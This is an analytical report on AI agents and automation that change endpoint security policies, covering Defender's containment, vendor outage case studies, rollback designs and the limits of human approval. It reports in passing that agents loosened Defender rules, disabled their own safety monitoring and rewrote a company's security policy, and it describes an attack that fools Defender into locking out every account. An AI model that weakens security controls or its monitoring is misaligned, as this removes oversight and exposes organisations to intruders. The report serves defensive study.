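At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft extended the same approach to unpatched software. *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) describes a Defender feature that protects a vulnerable system until the customer installs the patch, for example by limiting which machines can connect to it or tightening permissions. Microsoft says 38% of critical exposures from its monthly security updates remain unpatched for more than five days.

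Before an attack, an AI agent proposes a shield, which takes effect only after the customer approves it. The agent is part of Microsoft Perception, which *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) presents as the basis of the company's new security products. Once attack disruption detects an attack, Defender applies shields without approval. Microsoft therefore still requires human approval for preventive changes when there is no sign of an intruder, which is when a tuning agent would do most of its work.

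Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), an overview of changes to Defender, blurs this distinction by describing the feature as one that "autonomously protects exposed systems before and during active attacks". It also describes vulnerability shielding, a preview feature, as on by default. The more detailed description is more reliable, but customers should test which description is correct before relying on the approval step.

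Azure Adaptive Virtual Patching, announced the same day, applies the idea to workloads in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *The patch window is closing. Put time back on the defender’s side* (2026), it combines data on what an attacker needs to exploit each vulnerability with data on what the customer runs, including open ports and active processes. AI then selects restrictions on the network, the workload itself, or both, to reduce exposure while the customer prepares the permanent fix. The system can act on any vulnerability that matters to the customer's systems, even when no attack is in progress.

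On ordinary endpoints, Microsoft is adding a defence against "ClickFix" attacks, in which a fake web page persuades a user to copy and run a malicious command. Defender clears the command from the clipboard before the user can paste it. *Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft's companion overview of endpoint security, says the defence will reach all devices running Defender Antivirus by the end of the year. The defence is closer to a content update than a policy change, but the customer again gets a new automatic restriction without editing a policy.

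The table compares the Microsoft features whose terms are clearest.

| Feature | What triggers it | When it ends | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User containment | An account the attacker uses or has probably exposed | Microsoft calls it temporary | Release the account or exempt it in advance |
| Device isolation | A compromised workstation | After a time limit | Release it early or exempt its device group |
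| Group Policy hardening | Signs that an attacker will misuse Group Policy | Microsoft calls it temporary | Undo it from the incident |
| Preventive vulnerability shield | An unpatched flaw, plus the customer's approval | When the patch is fully deployed | Refuse it, roll it back or exclude devices |

All four only tighten settings, except that the earlier settings return when a restriction ends. None of them can switch an ASR rule from block to log-only, which Claude's agent did in the Defender trials. According to MalwareTips' *Microsoft adds AI-driven ransomware protection to Defender for Endpoint customers*, an older Microsoft feature could lower the aggressiveness of cloud-based blocking as well as raise it, based on live data and machine-learning predictions.

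### Other vendors' products

Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection feature resembles Microsoft's approach. When it detects an intruder working by hand on a machine, it temporarily turns on stricter blocking there. In July, Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reported.

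Bitdefender's PHASR (Proactive Hardening and Attack Surface Reduction) acts before an attack. It learns which tools each user normally runs and restricts risky ones the user does not seem to need, either automatically or after an administrator accepts its recommendation. This makes it the closest of these products to a tuning agent. Its usage data can miss tools that people need only occasionally, as can 30 days in log-only mode.

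Horizon3's evidence for NodeZero's tuning of Defender policies comes from attack graphs and a laboratory, not from customers' daily use. Microsoft's cases are real incidents at working organisations, but Microsoft chose which ones to publish.

### What 99.99% confidence leaves out

In Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, the company says that attack disruption stops attacks such as ransomware in an average of three minutes, contains tens of thousands of attacks a month and does so with a "99.99% confidence rating". Elsewhere it gives a lower number. Microsoft's technical documentation defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, and puts it at 99% or higher. Precision is the share of detections that are correct:

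precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

Both numbers can be true if 99% is the minimum and 99.99% the average. If Defender acted on 20,000 detections in a month, about 200 would be mistaken at 99% and two at 99.99%. Microsoft does not publish the number of detections, the number of mistakes, or how many accounts and machines a typical mistake affects. One false detection could lock out a single employee or a whole department.

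Microsoft uses machine learning, comparisons between its products and expert review to decide which detections were correct. That is reasonable for improving a product, and the company says it runs new detectors in audit mode and rolls them out gradually. But if a customer releases a wrongly contained account without reporting it, the error may never appear in the statistics. An independent auditor could take a random sample of containments and ask the customers what happened.

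Precision also doesn't measure missed attacks. A detector that acted on only 100 of 10,000 attacks, with no false alarms, would have a precision of 100% but miss 99% of the attacks. The three-minute average likewise leaves out any attacks that Defender didn't disrupt. If it is measured from the first alert, as the 128 seconds at QNET was, it also omits the time the intruder spent undetected.

The measure fits predictive shielding least well. Microsoft says the same confidence principles apply there, but predictive shielding restricts accounts that nobody has misused yet. Investigators can confirm afterwards that an attack was in progress, but not whether the attacker would have used a particular account, because Defender had already restricted it. A forecast could therefore be wrong about most of the restricted accounts and still count as correct if a real intruder was on the network.

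A comparison group would answer some of these questions. Microsoft may already have the data for one, since a detector in audit mode records attacks it would have acted on but did not. Comparing how those attacks developed with similar ones that Defender disrupted would show how much damage the containment prevented. The comparison would have to account for human responders, who also intervene, and for improvements to the detectors between audit mode and live use.

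Customers can collect part of the evidence themselves. Microsoft provides database queries that list when hardening policies were switched on or off on each device and which actions they blocked. After an incident, a security team could count how many of the blocked actions came from its own administrators. With enough incidents, this would give the customer the rate of wrongful blocks on its own network, which matters more to it than a global average.

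### Whether temporary tightening is safer

Microsoft argues for temporary hardening because "always-on hardening breaks operations", while detection alone and human responders are too slow. This is convincing for Group Policy, which administrators need for their ordinary work. Suppose an organisation loses ten hours of work each day that Group Policy is paused. It would lose 3,650 hours a year if the pause were permanent, and 30 if it paused Group Policy only on three days of suspected attack.

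The argument is weaker for restrictions that cause little disruption. The ASR rule against credential theft disrupts few businesses, so waiting for an attack before switching it on has little benefit and considerable risk. In the ransomware case, the attacker had already copied the domain's credential database by the second day, three days before Defender paused Group Policy. Temporary hardening protects only against the steps that follow detection, so it cannot replace a good lasting policy or remove the need for tuning.

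Where it applies, temporary hardening has advantages over an agent that searches for the best permanent settings. Evidence of an actual intruder makes it more likely that a restriction is justified. The change also expires automatically, and tightening settings by mistake does not normally give an attacker a new way in. These advantages shrink when the evidence is false or the restriction lasts longer than expected.

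A SANS Institute research paper, as summarised by daily.dev, demonstrated an allergy attack on Defender, a current commercial product. The attack imitates the signals of a serious intrusion and causes Defender to disable every account in Active Directory, including those of the domain administrators. A high precision rate offers little protection against this, because the rate describes past detections, and most past intruders were not trying to trigger a containment.

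According to the same summary, Microsoft advises keeping attack disruption on and tuning it by device group. But the SANS attack targets accounts, which have a separate exemption list. An organisation could exempt a few administrator accounts so that somebody can still sign in and undo the damage. Intruders most want those same accounts, so each exemption weakens the containment of real attacks. The best compromise is probably to exempt a small number of closely monitored emergency accounts.

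The length of a restriction is a poor measure of its risk, because an hour without a medication system can do more harm than a month without a rarely used reporting tool. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft representative acknowledged that wrongly isolating machines would significantly disrupt operations. For this reason, attack disruption was not allowed to act on key systems at that time. Microsoft now contains the addresses of compromised critical systems too, using narrower blocks intended to avoid lost productivity.

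Some temporary measures can last a long time. A vulnerability shield stays in place until the customer has fully deployed the patch, which may take months on a server that administrators are afraid to restart. If the software's maker never issues a patch, the shield becomes permanent unless someone removes it. A permanent shield needs the same testing and review as any other policy, and Microsoft is right to require approval for the preventive version.

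Lifting a restriction automatically is also risky because it loosens protection unattended. When the time limit on an isolated machine runs out, Defender reconnects it even if nobody has removed the intruder's software. A 12-hour isolation would have ended before the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure began responding to its break-in in September. A safer design would check the machine or ask a person before reconnecting it.

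Time limits would be more useful on exemptions than on restrictions, because nobody complains about an exemption that is no longer needed. Microsoft's instructions for exempting accounts and addresses from attack disruption describe only manual removal. If an administrator exempts an account for a weekend server migration, the exemption may still be in place a year later when an intruder steals the account's password.

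## Failed security changes and the limits of rollback

Deleting a forgotten exemption takes a minute, but it does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Similarly, rollback, or returning a policy to an earlier state, restores the settings but does not necessarily repair damage done in the meantime. The cost model in the Defender trials assigned almost no cost to switching off a troublesome rule. Incident reports from four security companies show that a company can often reverse a bad change within hours, but repairing the damage may take days.

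Most of these failures came from automation in which no AI made decisions. They are still relevant to AI agents that tune detection policies, because those agents' changes pass through the same kinds of consoles, update channels and sensors.

### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

On Friday 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender customers received a threat definition update with a mistake in one attack surface reduction (ASR) rule. The rule is meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions. Microsoft's Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explained that the faulty version also matched harmless files, mainly program shortcuts, and that Defender deleted them.

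Only machines that had the rule in block mode and had installed an affected update lost files. Customers who had followed Microsoft's advice to test the rule in log-only mode before switching to block were therefore exposed, while those still in log-only mode were not. The month of testing gave no protection because the update changed what the rule matched. A tuning agent's evidence about a rule can become outdated in the same way. Woodgate does not say why Microsoft's own tests missed the mistake or mention any role for AI.

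Microsoft first told customers to move the rule to log-only mode and then released a corrected update. Bradley quoted a Microsoft notice in *Attack surface reduction rule triggers a mess on Friday the 13* warning that the reversal "may take several hours to complete". Neither the mode change nor the update restored the deleted shortcuts. Customers had to run a repair script across their machines to restore them, and it worked for many applications but not all. Later versions also searched file snapshots that Windows may have kept, which helped only where a snapshot existed.

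Ten days after the incident, Microsoft was on version 5.0 of its script for restoring the deleted shortcuts. Some users had written their own because they found Microsoft's problematic, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*. Customers who had followed the emergency advice also had to remember to move the rule back to block mode, or they would be left with a weaker policy than before the incident.

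### The CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike regularly sends its sensor new patterns of suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024 it released two that concerned the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the format for these patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

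A program called the Content Validator had checked the patterns before release against the written format, which had 21 fields, but not against what the sensor supplied. A tuning agent's gate can fail in the same way if it checks a proposal against an inaccurate model of the network.

CrowdStrike had also released four patterns of this type between March and April without trouble. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives those successes as one reason for deploying the new ones. But all the earlier patterns had the wildcard, so their success was no evidence that a pattern without it would be safe. A tuning agent's record of harmless changes is similarly weak evidence that its first change of a new kind will be harmless.

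CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the patterns, which went straight to every machine that was online. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that connected later. But more than 8 million Windows machines had entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so an affected machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file.

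The company describes the patterns as behavioural rules, separate from the AI models that its sensor also runs.

### The automatic restore that cut off SentinelOne's customers

SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, lost its management consoles on 29 May 2025 because of an automatic restore. The company was moving its cloud network to a new control system, but the old one could still make changes. Creating a new account triggered the old system, which compared the network's settings with its own outdated records and overwrote them. It "restored an empty route table" (SentinelOne, 2025), which removed the connections between the company's services. No AI was involved, and a simple check to stop an empty route table from replacing a working one would have prevented the outage.

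The sensors on customers' machines kept working because they do not depend on a constant connection to the cloud. But customers could not log in to the console, and their scripts could not connect. If a tuning agent had loosened the wrong rule at 13:36, a minute before the routes disappeared, nobody could have reversed the change through the console for more than six hours. Recovery took that long partly because engineers had to restore some routes by hand. SentinelOne has since backed up all its route tables.

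### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare filters and delivers web traffic for about 20% of websites, by its own estimate (Krebs on Security, 2025). The faulty change behind its outage of 18 November 2025 comes closest to what a tuning agent does, because it was an automatic update to a machine-learning defence. That defence scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block.

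Cloudflare's software generates a new file of the features, or traits, that the model uses every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query behind the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that handled customers' traffic could take no more than 200. When a file exceeded that limit, the software failed instead of rejecting it, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. The model played no part in the change. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it. The company said it would in future check such files as strictly as user input, and a tuning agent's output needs the same checks.

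An automated test detected the errors within three minutes, but engineers took about two hours to be confident that the file was the cause. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The engineers wrongly suspected an attack, and a defensive agent with the same evidence might have tightened rules in response.

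On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the file caused no error messages. Every request received a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. A monitoring system that looked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

The second outage began on 5 December, while Cloudflare was strengthening its protection against a newly published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company was gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle them. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, through a different system that sends every change to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on the type of rule that ran the tool, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code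 for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

AI played no part in the December failure. Cloudflare took care with the main change but not with a side change that seemed harmless because it only turned something off. An organisation that tightened rules in stages but loosened them everywhere at once would make the same mistake.

### How long the repairs took

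The times below run from the start of each incident, according to the companies' own timelines.

| Incident | Machines or services affected | First alarm | Bad change reversed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, 2023 | Machines with one rule in block mode | Not published | Microsoft expected several hours | Repair script still changing after 10 days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | More than 8 million Windows machines | Not published | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after 11 days |
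| SentinelOne, 2025 | Consoles of commercial customers worldwide | 13 minutes | 6 hours 28 minutes | 20 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most of its network traffic | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 28% of its web traffic | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |

Recovery took longest where the damage was on customers' machines, which is where a tuning agent makes its changes. Cloudflare could repair its outages centrally because it runs the affected servers.

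All five failures were also easy to notice, because programs, consoles or websites stopped working. A change that quietly let attacks through would rarely lead to a public report, so the five cases are much better evidence about disruption than about weakened defences.

### Reports of AI agents changing security controls

There is less public evidence about AI agents. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told a security conference in March 2026 that an agent at a Fortune 50 company had rewritten the company's security policy. SwissFinanceAI's *An AI agent rewrote a Fortune 50 security policy* reports that the agent had valid credentials and removed a restriction while fixing a problem, and that no attacker had taken it over.

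The conference's programme, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), confirms that Kurtz gave a keynote about failures in the use of AI agents but does not include the anecdote. Outsiders cannot check what happened without the company's name, a timeline or a description of the policy. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in such accounts because it sells security products. If the account is accurate, better login checks would not have helped, because the agent was authorised to make the change.

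In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

There appears to be no detailed first-hand report of a tuning agent weakening endpoint policies on a working network. This is only slightly reassuring, because such agents are new and companies rarely publicise gaps in their defences. More reports may follow, since incident reporting is one of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

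### What remains after a rollback

A rollback fails if the machine cannot receive it. CrowdStrike's customers had this problem because their machines kept crashing, but a policy change could cause it without a crash, for example by blocking the tool that delivers policies. Staff can also lose access to the tools they need to make the repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that the company's own security systems caused this in both incidents.

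A rollback may not undo the effects of the earlier setting. The deleted shortcuts are a mild example. If a rule blocks the payroll program on the last day of the month, employees will still be paid late even if the program is allowed the next morning. If the rule stopped the program halfway through, somebody must also find out which employees it had already paid.

Missing records are harder to repair. SentinelOne could tell customers that reports from its own sensors were "delayed, not lost" because the data still existed and its systems processed the backlog the next day. An ASR rule that was off, or had an exclusion, leaves no such backlog. Investigators can search other telemetry, such as lists of programs that started, but they have to work out what the rule would have flagged.

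An intruder who gets in while protection is down can stay after it is restored. During Cloudflare's November outage, some customers bypassed the company to keep their websites online, which also removed its firewall. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites bypassed it for about eight hours, longer than the outage. Turner advised them to check whether anyone who had broken in was still there. One company he was working with had a huge increase in log entries and was struggling to separate attacks from noise.

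This risk remains even after a fast rollback. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another (the "breakout time"), which is only slightly longer than Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December. An intruder who has reached a second machine may no longer need the original gap. Any rollback of a loosened rule should therefore include a search for intruders, and the system should record which machines had the weaker setting and for how long, so that investigators know where to look.

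### Staged rollout

A staged rollout sends a change to successive groups of machines, called rings, starting with a small group often called a canary. CrowdStrike adopted this for its patterns after the 2024 crash. It now waits at each ring to collect data on a pattern's effects, and withdraws the pattern if it causes problems. Cloudflare already used a similar process for new software, which it reversed automatically if a measure such as the error rate crossed a limit. After its outages, it decided to do the same for changes to settings.

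The main benefit of releasing a change in stages is that fewer machines need repairs if it fails. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, a faulty change crashes every machine that receives it, and a technician needs 15 minutes to repair each one. If the change goes to every machine at once, the repairs take 2,500 hours. If it goes to 100 machines first and the company notices the crashes before continuing, they take 25 hours. Staging therefore limits the damage when machines cannot receive a fix or when a setting has lasting effects, although each affected machine is still as hard to repair.

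The early rings have to resemble the rest of the company. A first ring made up of the IT department's laptops may not include the payroll program, and even if it did, a one-day wait would probably miss the program's monthly run. Checks for error messages can also miss a failure, as they would have when the older version of Cloudflare's software wrongly gave traffic a bot score of zero without reporting an error.

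Staged rollout offers much less protection when an agent loosens a rule. The usual measures track whether machines and programs are working, and loosening a rule tends to make them work better. The change would therefore pass every ring even if it let attackers through. An intruder may need to compromise only one of the 100 machines in the first ring. Staging a loosened rule is useful mainly if the company runs the same simulated attack on the first ring and on machines that still have the old setting, then compares the results.

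Testing a change on a small canary group first delays its full deployment, which could matter when a policy needs urgent tightening. But the delay can be short if the likely failure would appear quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so two hours on a canary group would probably have exposed the crash. Attackers sometimes exploit a new flaw within a day, and two hours is a small part of that. Cloudflare, whose business depends on reacting quickly to attacks, concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

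### Last-known-good settings

A machine can also store its last working settings and restore them by itself if new ones fail. This requires neither a console nor a network connection, so it addresses cases where the machine cannot receive a fix. For example, a sensor could count crashes during startup and load the previous file after the second one. It would have to do this before reading the faulty file again.

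Cloudflare is building software that, if a settings file is corrupt or too large, will record the error and either use a known-good state or let traffic through without a bot score. Letting traffic through keeps websites online but with less protection, and Cloudflare says some services will probably let customers choose whether to allow or block traffic in such cases. On an endpoint, a hospital might choose to keep a medication system running without a rule, while a bank might prefer to stop a payment system.

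In SentinelOne's outage, the old control system restored the network to an empty saved state. Stored settings therefore need their own checks, including checks of how old they are and whether they contain what they should.

In a "last-known-good" policy, "good" usually means only that the machine started and its programs ran. A policy with every rule switched off meets that standard. A machine might therefore save a loosened policy as last-known-good and return to it after an administrator has tightened the rules again. An attacker who could crash the sensor might trigger this rollback deliberately. To prevent this, the machine could save a policy as last-known-good only if the policy also passes a security test.

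### Automatic expiry

Expiry gives a change an end time, after which the earlier setting returns unless somebody renews the change. It is most useful for loosened rules and exclusions. Krebs on Security published questions from Nicole Scott of the security firm Replica Cyber for companies that had bypassed Cloudflare. One was whether they planned to reverse their emergency changes or had let them become permanent. The customers who moved a Defender rule to log-only mode in January 2023 faced the same question. A three-day limit would have returned the rule to block mode automatically, although the system would first have had to check that the corrected update was in place.

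Expiry helps more the longer a change would otherwise be forgotten. Suppose attackers able to use a particular gap arrive at random, once every 1,000 hours on average. The probability that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which is 0.8% for a gap that expires after eight hours and 51% for the same gap left open for 30 days. Expiry reduces both the chance of an intrusion and the length of the gap in the records, but it does nothing about an intruder who arrived in the first hour.

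The end time of a temporary exclusion should be stored on the machine. If the console had to send an instruction to restore the rule, an outage like SentinelOne's would keep the gap open for another six hours. The system should also warn the people who asked for the exclusion that the program that needed it will stop working again when it expires. Otherwise they may ask for a permanent exclusion next time.

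### An agent that undoes its own failed repairs

A tuning agent could also check the result of each change and undo any that made things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system that does this for cloud services. Its language-model agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that fail.

The system follows a rule called transactional no-regression, which depends on a severity score:

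μ = w₁ × (number of alerts) + w₂ × (number of broken service commitments) + w₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. The system records the current state before each repair. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system recalculates the severity score. If the score has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the changes stay. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 partway through the repair but finishes at 9, so the changes stay.

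Each completed attempt ends with a score no higher than the one it started with, so no series of completed attempts can finish above the original score. However, the score can still rise during an attempt. Users would notice the temporary rise from 12 to 18, and on an endpoint an intruder could exploit such a rise.

The proof also assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. If Defender had done the same in January 2023, customers could have recovered their shortcuts much more easily. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in complex systems, especially when an action has effects outside the system.

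Another assumption is that only one agent changes the system at a time. On an endpoint, administrators, the vendor's autonomous layer and perhaps an intruder are making changes too. If a tuning agent restored an entire earlier state, it could release an account that Defender had contained in the meantime. STRATUS reduces this danger by undoing only its own actions, in reverse order.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%) on one benchmark and nine of 18 (50.0%) on another, while the best competing agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%. Much of its success depended on undoing failed attempts before trying again. On the first benchmark, it solved nine problems when it could undo and retry, three when it had to retry from the state its failed attempt had left, and two when it had only one attempt.

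The 50.0% may overstate how well STRATUS would perform in live systems. In eight problems on that benchmark, the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the failing components, which Chen and colleagues say may not work with real faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research in this area, finds that the evidence for safety measures of this kind comes mainly from software repositories and test environments.

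A loss of security may not trigger the undo, because the severity score does not measure security. Suppose every weight is 1 and an ASR rule is blocking the payroll program, which causes three alerts and breaks one service commitment, for a severity of 4. The agent switches the rule off, the alerts stop, payroll runs, and severity falls to 0, so STRATUS would keep the change. If an intruder then uses the technique that the rule had blocked, the disabled rule produces no alert and severity may stay at 0.

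The score can also lead the system to undo an improvement. If an agent tightens a rule and the rule starts to detect an intruder nobody had noticed, alerts might rise from zero to five. STRATUS would count this as a regression and loosen the rule while the intruder was still active.

Adding a security test to the score would help with both problems. After each change, the system could stage an attack and add 5 points for every step that succeeded. In the payroll example, switching the rule off would let one step through, so severity would rise from 4 to 5 and the system would undo the change. The system would have to repeat the attack several times before and after each change, because in the earlier trials Defender's response varied widely between attacks even when nobody had changed a setting. Somebody would also have to choose the number of points. At 3 per step, severity would fall from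 4 to 3, and the system would leave the rule off.

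## What human approval adds

A system that judges changes by a severity score based on alerts and outages will keep a change that lets intruders in, so many designers want a person to review each change before it takes effect. In the research that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed, defensive agents often need human approval, while offensive agents act more autonomously. How much approval helps depends on whether the approver can recognise a bad change and how long they have to review it.

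### What analysts know, and what they overlook

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Most of the false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches the behaviour it describes but that behaviour is legitimate. One customer sold furniture, and every sale of a "drop table" set off a rule against database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data.

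Eighteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that automated systems cannot detect threats and do the first analysis alone. They were defending their own jobs, but the interviews support their view to some extent, because analysts often needed to know the customer's business and network to judge an alarm. Analysts did not always have that knowledge, and one team investigated a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

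Analysts also pay more attention to noisy rules than to missed attacks. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or manage rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it produced and 16 by its false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One said the team would "turn off the rule if it goes haywire" and keeps people awake.

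An approver from such a team would share the tuning agent's bias towards loosening. If the agent proposes switching off a noisy rule, the approver sees the same evidence of noise, has no more evidence of missed attacks than the agent does, and will have fewer alerts to handle if they agree. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022 and were about network rules, but the incentive is the same on endpoints.

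One interviewee also said that it is very hard to judge a rule without testing it on real traffic. An approver who sees only the proposed setting has the same difficulty. Analysts also get little practice. In an earlier study of rule sets, Vermeer and van Eeten found that teams never modified most of their rules.

Analysts may judge an alarm correctly but explain it wrongly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six real cases from their own workplace. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

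Twelve people at one centre are too few to give a general rate, but the gap between 83% and 39% matters for policy changes because the cause of an alarm determines how wide an exception should be. In one of the cases, a scheduled scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner had set off the alarms. An analyst who knew only that the alarms were false might approve an exemption for the whole network, when exempting the scanner would be enough.

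### How people treat an AI's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People make errors of commission when they follow a system's bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem it did not flag, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The paper applies the idea of automation bias to language models that use security tools.

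Approving changes one at a time does little to protect against changes the agent should have proposed but didn't. In one Defender trial, Cisco's agent proposed only to disable a feature that was already off, and it finished with no protective rules on. An approver would have seen one harmless request, with no sign that three useful controls were still off, and would probably have accepted it.

The effort needed to disagree also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Most approval screens also make disagreeing harder, since a reviewer can accept a change with one click but has to investigate to refuse it with good reason.

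Adding an explanation does not reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A tuning system could show the approver the evidence about a rule and ask which mode the rule should be in before revealing the agent's proposal.

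Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied this kind of reliance in daily work in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Two of the researchers joined a university's security operations centre as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Experienced colleagues could use it during the last four months. When they consulted it on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, although this figure relies on their own estimates of how long manual work took.

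Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of reuse mainly to how easy the output was to check. The assistant presented its evidence in the format analysts already used and attached screenshots of what it had looked up. This is a good model for approval requests. But the 90% measures acceptance, and the researchers did not plant errors to see whether anyone would notice. The assistant also had read-only access, so a mistake could waste an investigation but could not weaken a policy.

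There is still little direct evidence about security staff. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how different displays of an AI's confidence affect analysts' decisions.

### How often people say yes

The best recent figures on approval come from programming agents, which ask their users before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

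A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do disagree when given something substantial to read, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

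People refused only six commands that the automatic check had allowed. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted the testers throughout.

Security administrators would probably catch more than these results suggest. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The decline over a session is more likely to occur among administrators too, because it fits earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

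Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may also have differed between the two groups.

The automatic check also has weaknesses. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it missed 17%, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Changing a policy that covers thousands of machines is surely high-stakes.

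Approval can also fail because the request is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often approval prevented damage.

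Experienced Claude Code users may be replacing approval with supervision. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they let the tool act automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. This works because the programmer is watching the screen, so it would not work for an agent that changes endpoint policies unattended overnight.

### Forty changes a day

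If a tuning agent proposes 40 changes a day and one person spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 6 hours 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. The reviewer may need all ten minutes to search the telemetry, see which machines the change affects and ask the owner of a blocked program about it. At one minute each, the reviews take 40 minutes, but the reviewer can check little beyond the agent's summary.

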